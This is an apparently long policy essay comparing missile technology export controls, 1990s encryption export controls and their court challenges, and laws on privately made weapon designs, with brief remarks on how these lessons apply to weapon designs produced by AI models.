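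A software receiver has no manufacturer to build in a limit that users cannot alter. General-purpose radio equipment records the satellite signals, and a program on an ordinary computer works out the position. University researchers have published such programs, with their source code, for teaching and research. The published code fits badly into an entry written for "receiving equipment".

It is hard to know how much missile programmes have gained from this. A receiver that works on a laboratory bench needs much more work before it can survive a launch, and a programme with state backing could probably have obtained unrestricted receivers anyway. Publication undid the speed limit, which was only a few lines of code, but the rest of the entry has remained more effective. Software alone cannot read the encrypted signals, because governments hold the keys, and resistance to jamming depends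 partly on special antennas.

### Free autopilots

An autopilot keeps an aircraft stable and flies it along a route. Writing one used to take a specialist team. ArduPilot, a free program that hobbyists began writing in the late 2000s, made a capable autopilot available to anyone willing to set it up on a small circuit board. Its users include farmers, surveyors, researchers and soldiers.

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched more than a hundred small drones from lorries that had carried them deep into Russia, and attacked several air bases that housed long-range bombers. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, but American officials told Reuters they estimated that about 20 were hit and ten destroyed. The technology news site 404 Media reported that footage from the operation showed ArduPilot on the operators' screens, and Chris Anderson, one of the project's founders, publicly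 recognised it. The footage is good evidence that the operators used the software, but it doesn't show how much of the flying the software did.

The MTCR did not apply to these drones, although Russia and Ukraine are both members. It covers autopilots designed or modified for rockets and drones that can fly at least 300 km, and small battery-powered drones have a much shorter range. Lorries carried them close to their targets. The regime's founders expected the danger to come from large weapons that one state fired at another from its own territory, so they set a performance threshold that does not cover cheap weapons delivered by road.

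The attack shows how little a control on flight software could now do to restrict weapons of this class, though not that the control failed at its intended purpose. Nobody had to buy, steal or smuggle the program, or apply for a licence that could have revealed who wanted it. The hard parts for the Ukrainians were building the drones, hiding them and getting them across a border.

China has responded to the spread of drones by controlling the hardware. Since 18 November 2026, its exporters have needed authorisation to sell autopilots specially designed for drones, according to *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. The measure also covers certain engines, radios and long-endurance aircraft. For some common drones, exporters can use a lighter procedure and obtain a certificate by filing information before each shipment, so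 Beijing will learn about every sale but seldom need to refuse one.

China is not a member of the MTCR, though it has agreed to apply the Guidelines, and it is better placed than any member to control the hardware that free programs need. AFP's *China tightens export controls on dual-use drones* (2026) reports that one Chinese company, DJI, has more than two-thirds of the world drone market, and a government whose firms make most of the equipment can monitor who buys it. Few other governments could copy this approach, and it would be less effective if buyers found boards and sensors elsewhere.

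### The United States loosens its own rules

Under the 1987 threshold, a large drone counts as a kind of cruise missile. By the 2010s, armed forces were buying large, slow drones mainly to watch borders and strike insurgents, and American firms complained that the presumption of denial let others take the market. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) cites reports that China and the United Arab Emirates, which are not members, have exported Category I drones. The Emirati government denies doing so.

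American officials first took the complaint to the regime. They submitted a paper in 2017, proposed in 2018 that members treat drones below a certain speed as Category II, and revised the proposal in October 2019. The members did not agree, and in July 2020 the Trump administration acted alone. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Change to the License Review Policy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), officials review applications to export large drones case by case if the drones fly slower than 800 km an hour. The presumption of denial still applies to slow drones that a buyer means to use for weapons of mass destruction, and to cruise missiles and other fast systems. The bureau expected only about twenty more applications a year, because American firms made few commercial drones of that size.

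The legal basis for the new U.S. policy on drone exports was "national discretion", each member's freedom in applying the rules. In *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, Ford (2020), the assistant secretary of state responsible for the policy, presented it as a way to implement the presumption of denial responsibly. The Biden administration kept the policy.

President Biden then extended the idea to missiles. His January 2025 memorandum gave officials more flexibility to approve certain Category I missiles, drones and space launchers for partners with strong export controls. In September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Reuters report that the change could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 large MQ-9 drones. Because the MTCR has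 never covered manned aircraft, treating large drones like fighters frees them from most of its restraints, though they remain on its control list.

Vann Van Diepen, a former official who ran American nonproliferation policy, makes the most detailed objection to the January memorandum in *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy*. He argues that the United States will end up helping foreign firms that compete with its own, but he is more worried about how the memorandum treats space launchers. These use virtually the same technology as ballistic missiles, and Western governments have relied on that fact to oppose space launches by Iran and North Korea. If Washington helps a friendly country's space programme while refusing to help the same country's missile programme, it accepts a distinction between the two that it has told others to reject. Other members can also claim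 national discretion and arm their own friends, who may be America's adversaries.

Reformers answer that American policy had been stricter than the regime required. Wilson and Swope (2025), in *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform*, argue that Washington had turned a presumption of denial into a policy of denial, which neither allies nor rivals copied. They say this harmed the United States without preventing much, and cite South Korea, which came to rely on Russian suppliers for space technology. Pranay Vaddi and Ola Craft, both formerly of the National Security Council, defend the memorandum in CSIS's *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary to Help Allies*. They argue that allies with good conventional missiles have less reason to build nuclear weapons. On the commercial point, they note that foreign competitors already exist and that American space companies import many of their parts.

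The South Korean example is the reformers' best evidence. The refusal did not stop South Korea from getting a launcher, and it gave Russia a customer and some influence that the United States might have had. But one example involving a close ally is weak evidence of how other exporters will use their discretion, which is Van Diepen's main concern. He warned in a 2018 speech that relaxing the rules for slow drones could make it easier to justify relaxing them for missiles. He meant a decision by the whole regime, which has not happened, but the United States made the same move in its own policy within seven years.

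Most of this happened because China and others were already selling comparable drones. A government that tried to restrict its own companies' AI models would face the same complaint about lost sales as soon as a foreign model could do similar work. The complaint would probably come sooner than it did with drones, because customers can switch models without building a factory or training a crew.

### Thirty-five vetoes

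Consensus was already hard to reach before relations with Russia collapsed. In 2011, members of the Missile Technology Control Regime could not agree on admitting new members. Italy blocked India's application in 2015 and relented the next year. The American drone proposal failed after two years of revisions, though the public record doesn't show which members opposed it.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made matters much worse. The regime's chair was a Russian diplomat. Under the statement from the Sochi plenary, he was to stay in the post until the 2022 meeting (Murphy, 2021), so he was still chair for the first eight months of the war.

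The publicly documented Russian vetoes, however, occurred in the Wassenaar Arrangement. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a summary of events in 2025, reports that a Russian veto there stopped several additions, and that the European Union and a growing number of governments adopted the controls anyway. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* describes the European version, which added quantum computers and equipment for making semiconductors. Governments that agree can still act together outside the formal group, but buyers may then find suppliers in countries that did not join them.

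The MTCR has had less open conflict and little activity. The only change in the March 2024 Annex was to an entry on a type of steel. The European Union's November 2025 list still drew on that edition, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). Russian obstruction may explain the inactivity, or members may have had few proposals.

Vaddi and Craft accuse Russia of circumventing the Guidelines by importing Iranian drones. The charge is slightly imprecise, because the Guidelines restrict what members export and Iran is not a member. The more serious problem is that members also use the regime to exchange intelligence about suspicious buyers and refused sales, and they can hardly speak freely about Iranian and North Korean purchasing in front of a government that buys weapons from both. Russia's presence therefore probably harms this exchange more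 than it harms the control list itself. Wilson and Swope suggest that members either work by "consensus minus one", which would let them overrule Russia, or form a new group without it.

### Did missile programmes slow down?

The Congressional Research Service notes that observers widely regard the MTCR's standards as effective. This is hard to prove because no one can observe what would have happened over the past four decades without the regime, and governments abandon weapons programmes for many reasons.

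The usual example of success is the Condor II, a ballistic missile that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq pursued together in the 1980s. European firms supplied much of the engineering. Argentina gave up the project in the early 1990s under heavy American pressure and later joined the regime. The Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, also credits the regime with helping to persuade Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan to shelve missile or space-launch programmes.

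Vaddi and Craft argue the opposite using two of the same countries, South Korea and Taiwan. Both had ballistic missile programmes in 1987 and went on to build sophisticated missiles despite the MTCR. The two accounts are compatible if the controls mostly delayed these programmes. Any delay in South Korea is hard to credit to the MTCR in particular, because a separate understanding with Washington limited the range of its missiles. In 2012 the two governments agreed to raise that limit to 800 km.

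The controls clearly failed with North Korea and Iran. Lewis, Stein and LaFoy (2016) point out in *Egypt's Missile Programs* that North Korea's programme began with missiles from Egypt. That transfer happened before the MTCR existed, and North Korean engineers learned to copy and enlarge the missiles. North Korea then became a supplier itself, and no consensus among MTCR members could restrain it. Vaddi and Craft observe that North Korea and Iran now export missiles and drones to Russia. Russia belongs to the MTCR, whose members withheld this technology from both countries for decades.

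The trade in complete missiles did change, and open sales of missiles with a range above 600 km have been rare. Apart from American sales to Britain, NTI counts only one such transfer, China's sale to Saudi Arabia in 1988. That count looks too low, because most histories say North Korea sold missiles of that range to Pakistan and Iran in the 1990s. The uproar over the Saudi deal helped to strengthen the missile control regime.

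The programmes that stopped or stalled depended on foreign companies, and their governments wanted good relations with the countries where those companies were based. North Korea had little to lose by defying those countries, and enough time to train its own engineers. The MTCR worked best when it could cut a programme off from other people's skill as well as their parts. European governments could find the engineers who worked on the Condor because they had employers, passports and export licences to apply for. If a government gets part of that help from an AI model on its own computers, MTCR members have nobody to trace for that part, although the government would still need the metals, propellants and test equipment on the rest of the control list.

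## Why did cryptography export controls give way, and what was left of them?

A missile programme that copies a free autopilot still needs an engine, but anyone with a computer can run a copied encryption program. The United States nevertheless spent most of the 1990s trying to license encryption programs as munitions, and largely gave up in January 2000.

Encryption scrambles a message using a mathematical procedure, called a cipher, and a secret number, called a key. Only someone with the right key can unscramble it. William Lowell, who ran the State Department's arms licensing office, said in a court declaration that the government worried that if good encryption spread abroad, foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers could hide their messages from American eavesdroppers. The State Department therefore kept nearly all encryption on the Munitions List, and the National Security Agency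 (NSA), which does the eavesdropping, advised it on licences.

Officials set the export limits by key length. They generally let companies export commercial products with 40-bit keys, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* (2001). Banks and the foreign subsidiaries of American firms could sometimes get the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit cipher that the government had adopted in 1977 for its own unclassified data. IBM's original design for DES had a 128-bit key, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), and the company reportedly shortened it after talks with the NSA.

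### Forty bits

A bit is a one or a zero, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. If the cipher has no flaw, an eavesdropper has to try keys until one works. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key this way in 3.5 hours, using idle university computers.

A 56-bit key is 16 bits longer, so the same search on the same computers would take 2^16, or 65,536, times as long. That is about 229,000 hours, or 26 years. For a 128-bit key the multiplier is 2^88, and the search would take roughly 10^23 years, or 10^17 years on computers a million times faster.

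The 26 years shrank quickly with better equipment. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, unveiled a machine, built for less than $250,000, that found a 56-bit key in under three days. Six months later, with help from nearly 100,000 ordinary PCs, it found one in 22 hours and 15 minutes. The NSA had far more money and could presumably have done this much earlier. The EFF claimed that the government set the export limit at whatever the NSA could crack, and these figures make that plausible.

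American law never limited the encryption that people could use within the United States, but the export rule affected them anyway. Few companies wanted to build and support two versions of every product, and a company that shipped only one had to ship the weak one. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes this as indirect influence over the domestic market.

### A free program and a printed book

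In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that let anyone with a personal computer encrypt email. A 1992 version used a Swiss cipher with 128-bit keys. People posted PGP on American websites and bulletin boards, and copies soon circulated abroad.

The Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for about three years over possible export violations. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015) note in *Doomed to Repeat History*, a study of the period for the think tank New America, that the uploads had gone only to sites in the United States. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him, so no court ruled on whether he had exported anything. Later that year, the Commerce Department wrote new encryption rules under which posting encryption software online counted as an export unless the person took adequate precautions to keep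 foreigners from downloading it.

Export controls were harder to apply to printed code. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's entire source code, the text that programmers write and read, as a book in a typeface that was easy to scan. Officials did not stop its sale abroad. Two years later PGP's makers sent a newer version overseas in printed volumes, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. The government could hardly require licenses for books without interfering with ordinary publishing, although the Commerce Department reserved a right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan.

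Exporting the text in print was slow and somewhat absurd, but it shows how little the control could do against people willing to take the trouble. It also suited the government's critics, who wanted a judge to explain why text that was legal to export on paper counted as a munition on a disk.

### The book and the disk

In February 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which prints the source code of several ciphers. The department said the book was outside its jurisdiction. He then asked about a diskette with the same code on it, and the department classified the diskette as a defence article.

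Karn sued and lost in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Judge Charles Richey held that the Arms Export Control Act barred him from reviewing what officials put on the Munitions List. He was willing to assume that the code was speech, but he reasoned that the government was restricting the diskette because of what it could do, not the ideas in it, so a fairly lenient constitutional test applied. Karn objected that people abroad could already get these ciphers. Richey treated that as a dispute over the President's foreign policy, which a court should not decide. He also thought the distinction between book and disk was rational, because Karn conceded that typing in the code from the book took more time and effort.

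*Karn case challenging crypto rules* (McCullagh, 1997) reports that the judges and lawyers at the appeal argued over whether a cipher's text was more like a tank guidance system or a Shakespearean sonnet. The appeals court sent the case back because the rules had changed. In February 1999 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (1999) ordered a hearing solely on whether the diskette and the printed code differed in any way that mattered to someone building a working program. The rules changed again before the court could answer. Karn let the case go as moot, and wrote in *The Applied Cryptography Case* that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted."

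### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein got further. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had noticed that the rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, related programs that reduce data to a short fingerprint. He wrote Snuffle, a short program that turned any such function into an encryption system, partly to show that the distinction was foolish. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the source code, a paper about the method and a set of instructions in English. After he sued in 1995, the department dropped the requirement for the paper.

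A district judge ruled for Bernstein three times. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring them to get a licence before publishing was therefore a prior restraint, the kind of restriction on speech that American courts distrust most. Such a rule can survive only with tight safeguards, and this one had few. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. Applications that went to the President had no deadline for a decision, and no court could review a refusal.

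The government's main argument bears directly on weapon designs. Its lawyers said that source code differs from blueprints, recipes and how-to manuals because it can control a computer without telling the user anything. The majority answered that a computer cannot run source code until someone converts it into machine instructions, called object code. It added that expression does not lose its protection because it also has a useful function. Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, thought that most people who receive encryption code want to use it, not read it, so exporting it is closer to conduct than to speech. The majority had the better evidence, because Bernstein had filed many statements from working cryptographers and the government had filed nothing to rebut them, but Nelson was surely right about most users.

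The Ninth Circuit soon agreed to rehear the case with a larger panel and withdrew the ruling, in a one-paragraph order also titled *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999). The rehearing never produced a judgment, because Commerce rewrote its rules in January 2000 and told Bernstein a month later that he could post his code. He kept suing over what remained of the rules. In October 2002, the government told the court it would not enforce several portions of them, according to a Bernstein press release reprinted in McCullagh's *DOJ says Bernstein encryption case is moot, should be dismissed* (2002). The judge dismissed the case the following year.

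Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him he could export the relevant chapter of his textbook on paper but would need a licence for an electronic copy that contained the controlled code. He sued and lost in the district court, but the Sixth Circuit reversed the decision in *Junger v. Daley* in April 2000. The judges held that source code, like a musical score, is protected speech even though most people cannot read it. They also said that national security can outweigh the interest in speech, but that the government would have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it. They sent the case back for the lower court to consider under the new regulations.

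Junger argued afterwards, in an account reprinted in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, that his was now the leading case. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* instead treats Bernstein's 1997 district court victory as the leading case. This continuing disagreement suggests that the litigation settled little.

The Supreme Court never heard any of the three cases. The Ninth Circuit expressly did not rule on object code, so it is unsettled whether a compiled program, which hardly anyone reads, has the same protection as its source code. No court decided whether a licensing rule with firm deadlines and judicial review would have been lawful. In Bernstein, the government did not claim that publishing Snuffle would cause the country immediate and irreparable harm, the classic ground for stopping a publication in advance,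 but it might well make that claim about a weapon design.

### Eight hundred and five products

While lawyers argued over the controls, industry was counting foreign competitors. The best-known count, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, George Washington University, June 1999), found 805 hardware and software products containing encryption, made in 35 countries outside the United States. Britain made the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 of the 805 products used ciphers stronger than DES.

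The researchers were updating a database that the security firm Trusted Information Systems had kept since 1993 and that listed 656 foreign products in December 1997. They posted a call for information on mailing lists and newsgroups, read trade magazines and buyers' guides, and found most of the new products by searching the web. Over the years, the database's keepers had also bought or downloaded some products, and they judged foreign products comparable in quality to American ones on average.

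This method measures which products were available, not how many people used them. A freeware program with a dozen users counted the same as a commercial suite with thousands of corporate customers. The work also received part of its funding from Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that lobbied for looser rules, and two of the five researchers worked for Network Associates, which sold encryption. The Clinton administration did not really dispute that strong foreign products existed, but argued that few people used them and that the next generation of products could still be steered in another direction.

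The survey's examples of individual companies are stronger evidence. Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994, offered banks better encryption than they could get in exported Netscape or Microsoft browsers. In 1998, a committee advising the Commerce Department credited it with half of the European internet banking market. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a program that passed traffic from American browsers with weak encryption through its own 128-bit encryption. So the American limit did not stop foreign customers from using strong encryption with American browsers, and it created a sale for a European company.

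Industry and privacy groups repeatedly took these surveys to Congress. An earlier version appeared in testimony to two subcommittees, and the Congressional Research Service included the 1999 figures in its briefings for members. A bill to loosen the rules, the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act, would have required the government to permit an export when a comparable product was on sale abroad without effective restrictions.

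Under the law at the time, surveys of foreign products had no legal force. When President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department in 1996, his order said that exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" elsewhere. The order stopped the statute's foreign-availability provisions from applying to encryption, and said the government could not disclose the relevant facts without revealing secrets. The surveys could therefore persuade politicians, but exporters could not use them to compel a licence.

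### The bargain over spare keys

In April 1993 the administration announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy so that investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen to calls. Almost everyone who submitted written comments opposed it. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption while preventing the government from listening, which ended the chip's prospects as a product for the public.

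Officials then offered to let companies export stronger encryption if they built in "key recovery", which meant a third party would keep a spare key to a customer's data. The transfer to Commerce in late 1996 was part of the offer.

| From | What an American company could generally sell abroad, outside embargoed countries |
|---|---|
| Early 1990s | 40-bit keys; 56-bit for some banks and American-owned subsidiaries |
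| December 1996 | 56-bit keys, if the company agreed to develop key recovery within two years; any length with key recovery |
| 1998 | 56-bit keys after one review, with no promise; longer keys for banks, insurers, health care and some others |
| January 2000 | Any length after one review, to non-government buyers; "retail" products to governments as well |

The trade failed mainly because foreign customers had no reason to buy a product whose spare key might be available to American investigators. A German bank could buy from Brokat instead. Commerce's advisory committee reported that foreign governments and competitors were telling customers that all American encryption had a back door. Washington asked other governments to adopt the same system so that buyers would have no alternative, but the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the European Commission declined in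 1997. A group of leading cryptographers warned that year that a key recovery system on the scale police wanted would be costly, complex and less secure for everyone.

It had some success in the Wassenaar Arrangement. In December 1998 the members lifted controls on products with keys of up to 56 bits but agreed to control mass-market software with keys longer than 64 bits. Their shared rules had previously allowed exports of such software with keys of any length. Each member still decided how strictly to license it.

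Meanwhile the SAFE Act had gathered 258 sponsors, a majority of the House of Representatives. It might still have failed, since two of the five committees that considered it rewrote it to be much more restrictive, and the administration opposed it. On 16 September 1999, before any floor vote, the White House announced that it would let companies export retail encryption of any key length. It also promised law enforcement money for a technical centre at the FBI to help police deal with encrypted evidence by other means.

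### What the rules became

The regulations of January 2000 replaced most licences with a technical review. A company sent its product to the government, waited up to thirty days and could then sell it to almost any private buyer in the world. For some products it had to report its sales afterwards. Published source code was subject to lighter rules, which removed the earlier doubt about programs like PGP.

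The Bureau of Export Administration's (now BIS) *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) gives some idea of the effect. Officials processed 1,094 encryption licence applications in the 2000 fiscal year, 37% fewer than the year before. They approved 842, worth about $1.9 billion, and refused nine, worth about $3 million. The bureau admitted that it could enforce the rules more easily on commercial products than on open-source ones. One company told the bureau that sellers had no way to verify a buyer who paid over the internet.

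Encryption is still on the Commerce Control List, and the current rules keep the same outline. Most ordinary products, such as phones and browsers, need no licence for most countries. Exporters can ship many others without a licence if they meet the conditions of a licence exception for encryption. Companies classify their own less sensitive products and send BIS a yearly list. BIS still reviews items such as chips, developers' toolkits and powerful network equipment, and the makers of some of these report their sales twice a year. Exporters still need a licence to sell to embargoed countries, or to sell certain advanced products to some foreign governments.

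Published encryption source code generally falls outside the regulations. Until 2021, developers had to email BIS and the NSA to say where they had posted it, but now they must do so only for code that uses non-standard ciphers. A finished program can also be exempt if its source code is public. Most of the published encryption software that is still controlled has secret source code.

The remaining controls therefore serve mainly to inform the government. They do little to deny or delay anyone's access to encryption, but officials see the designs of many products before foreign customers do, and a company that skips the review breaks the law. This early look at commercial products is probably useful to an agency that breaks codes.

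### Weak ciphers in 2015

Export-grade encryption from the 1990s remained available after the rule that led to it had ended. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on a cipher. Engineers had included weak export-grade options in that negotiation so that American and foreign software could communicate, and many servers still offered them long after 2000.

In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a server could interfere with the negotiation so that the server used an export-grade key, which faulty browsers on Apple and Android devices accepted. The key was 512 bits long, but its length can't be compared with that of a DES key, because it was an RSA key, which attackers break by factoring a large number instead of trying every key. By 2015 anyone could break such a key in hours and then read passwords and other private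 data. Kehl and colleagues recount that the flaw affected connections to hundreds of thousands of websites, possibly millions. Two months later researchers announced Logjam, which exploited leftover support for export-grade keys in a different method of agreeing on keys.

Kehl and colleagues blame both flaws on the decision to split products into domestic and export grades. That is fair, although the engineers who left obsolete options in place for fifteen years share some of the blame. The victims included Americans, whom the rule was never meant to restrict. Governments that require a weakened version of widely used software for foreign customers also risk harming their own citizens, because software is copied into other software and nobody keeps track of where it went.

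### Finished product or one input?

The obvious explanation is that encryption controls collapsed and missile controls did not because encryption code is the finished product. Anyone who compiles PGP has a working encryption program, while someone with a missile design still has to build the missile, using materials and machines that governments can watch for.

Missile controls are a partial test of this explanation, and they fit it. Controls that covered only software, such as free autopilots and the speed limit in satellite receivers, gave way much as the control on PGP did, but controls lasted longer where a missile depended on hardware or on a secret that governments held.

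But this explains only why the government could not keep encryption from a determined person. That had been true since PGP went abroad in 1991, and the controls lasted almost nine more years because their main target was ordinary users. The law professor Michael Froomkin argued in 1996 that American policy aimed to keep strong cryptography out of mass-market products abroad. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser or telephone, and throughout the 1990s much of what came with American software was weak. The controls delayed strong encryption for these users, and PGP did little to change that.

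Commercial demand better explains why the controls gave way when they did. By the late 1990s banks and shops wanted to do business online, and customers would not trust them without strong encryption. The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, projected in 1998 that the controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. That was a guess about an industry that barely existed, but a projected loss that large helps explain why the bill to relax the controls drew 258 sponsors. Missile designs have no comparable commercial demand, because very few businesses outside the arms trade have ever needed one.

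Foreign supply gave the companies their best argument against the controls, and it ruined key recovery by giving customers an alternative. It can weaken controls on hardware too. Lost sales helped to loosen the American rules on large drones in 2020, even though a drone takes a factory to build.

The influence of the courts is harder to judge. They never issued a final ruling against the controls, and Karn lost outright at trial. But the White House announced its retreat four months after Bernstein won on appeal, and the new rules exempted published source code, which all three plaintiffs wanted to distribute. The government may have changed the rules to avoid risking a Supreme Court decision. That would explain the source code exemption fairly well, but not why companies could suddenly sell strong commercial products, which none of the three cases concerned.

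Demand for encryption and its supply from abroad probably did the most to end the controls. Because encryption programs are software, once the government stopped restricting them it had no physical material or equipment to restrict instead, as it does with the propellant and machine tools used to make weapons.

A weapon design produced by an AI agent is one input among many, as with missiles, but the agent itself is more like encryption, because millions of people want it for ordinary work. Requiring licences for capable agents in general would therefore meet broad commercial opposition. A rule against supplying particular weapon designs would meet much less, because few lawful customers would miss them.

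## Can a state restrict a design that a private person makes alone?

In Case A, a citizen gets a controlled design from a model in her own country and keeps it at home. If she runs the model on her own computer or draws the design herself, nobody has supplied it, so a rule against supplying weapon designs does not apply. Export law does not cover her either, because Congress wrote it for trade across borders. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1992) trace the department's authority to a statute that lets the President control "the export and import" of military items and services. The catch-all rule for missile programmes, in the eCFR, also covers an "in-country" transfer, but that means a change of user or use inside a foreign country.

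Of the ITAR's rules, the registration requirement comes closest to restricting a design that a private person makes alone. American companies that manufacture military items must register with the State Department even if they never export anything. But the rule applies only to people in that business, and it exempts anyone whose business is confined to producing unclassified technical data. A private person who only makes designs therefore does not have to register.

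### Laws about objects

Most other American weapons laws apply to objects. Under federal law, people may make an ordinary gun at home for their own use without a licence, as long as a metal detector can find it. They need advance approval to make a machine gun, a silencer or a "destructive device", a class that includes bombs, grenades and many rockets. A 2004 statute sets a minimum of 25 years in prison for building or possessing a missile system designed to hit aircraft, or launchers or specially designed parts for one. People need a federal licence to make explosives as a business, and the Federal Aviation Administration restricts launches of all but small rockets.

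All of these laws apply when somebody makes, buys or launches something. News Radio KOTA's *Ukrainian national who completed Air Force officer training convicted* (2026) describes a man's conviction on five federal counts after authorities found objects they could seize, namely a gun-printing operation and illegal silencers from China.

Prosecutors can act earlier by charging an attempt, but they must prove that the person intended the crime and took a substantial step towards it. A missile design would probably be enough if it were found with propellant and a message naming a target, but probably not on its own, since people also draw weapons out of curiosity or hoping to sell them to an army. Conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people, so it does not cover someone who plans only with a computer program.

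In 1999 Congress made it a crime to teach people how to make explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction, or to distribute instructions, if the person sharing the information intends a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient does. This law does not cover someone who makes a design and shares it with no one. The statutes on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons prohibit "development", which could include design work done alone, but no equivalent statute covers conventional missiles.

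### Countries that punish possession

Some democracies punish people for information they keep privately. In Britain, the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or record information likely to be useful to a person preparing an act of terrorism. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the accused planned anything, but the accused can plead a reasonable excuse, such as journalism. In 2015, New South Wales, in Australia, made it an offence to possess digital blueprints for making a gun on a 3D printer or milling machine, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. Canada's narrower 2023 law applies only to people who have such files in order to make or traffic guns.

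A state can restrict a design that a private person makes alone, but it will seldom know that the design exists. Police presumably find most such files while searching a house or phone for some other reason. These laws serve only the last of a control's four functions, which is to provide legal grounds for punishment, though they may also deter people who fear a search.

An American law restricting such designs would face a First Amendment challenge. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man for having obscene films in his own home. The Court expressed no opinion on other kinds of recorded material, and it mentioned defence information as a case where the government might have compelling reasons to ban possession. It has never decided whether the government may punish someone for possessing a weapon design she drew up herself.

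### Secret from birth

American law already treats one category of information as secret because of its subject, no matter who produces it. Congress created this category, "Restricted Data", in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept it when it rewrote the Act in 1954. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the nuclear material used in them, and on the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified.

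Ordinarily, an official must decide to classify information, and the government must own or control it. Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act is secret without any such decision, so lawyers call it "born secret". Read literally, the Act covers a warhead design that a physicist works out at home, even if she has never met a government scientist.

Even then, she may not have committed a crime. The Act punishes anyone who acquires or discloses Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or who discloses it with reason to believe it will be used to do so. Its separate ban on developing atomic weapons might apply if she meant to build one. The government's most useful power is probably to seek an injunction before she publishes. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, used public documents to write a term paper on how to design a fission bomb, and prosecutors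 never charged him.

### The Progressive

In 1979 the government used its power to seek an injunction against *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly magazine. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, had spent months reading public sources, touring weapons plants and interviewing people to work out how a hydrogen bomb is designed. He wrote an article for the magazine to show that official secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons. The editors sent the draft out for checking, and a copy reached the Department of Energy. Officials said it contained Restricted Data and offered to rewrite the sensitive passages, but the magazine refused.

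The Justice Department sued in March 1979, and Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish, the first such order in American history as far as he knew. Warren accepted that the article was not a guide to building a bomb at home, since that takes a large industry, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. His order, like export controls, was meant to delay weapons development. He thought the case differed from that of the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War that newspapers had won the right to print in 1971, because those documents were about the past.

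The secret then came out in other ways. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found mistakenly declassified reports on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory. Charles Hansen, a California programmer who collected material on nuclear weapons, set out similar ideas in a long letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. On 16 September 1979 a small Madison paper, the *Press Connection*, printed the letter. The Justice Department dropped the case the next day, saying there was no longer a secret to protect. *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue, and nobody was prosecuted.

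The government may also have been glad to avoid a ruling. An appeals court had heard arguments a few days earlier, and a decision against the government could have weakened the whole born-secret doctrine. No appeals court has decided whether that doctrine is constitutional when applied to information that a private person worked out alone.

The injunction delayed one magazine for about six months. It could not stop Hansen, whom the government had not sued and who was already working on the same problem. Such an order works when few people can solve the problem, and a capable AI model would presumably enable more people to solve it.

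### Why missile guidance is different

The born-secret rule applies to a nuclear missile's warhead but generally not to its guidance system, because the statutory definition covers atomic weapons and nuclear material. The government classifies much guidance work, but only work that it owns, pays for or controls. An engineer who writes guidance software alone, without a government contract, is therefore outside the classification system.

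Congress had reasons to treat atomic energy separately. In 1946 the United States was the only country with the bomb, and the government owned the factories and the nuclear material, so hardly anyone outside the government had a lawful reason to use the information. Guidance technology, however, developed alongside civil aviation and spaceflight. A rule that made all data on guiding a flying vehicle secret from the moment it was created would cover data used in university courses, airliners and the free autopilots that farmers use.

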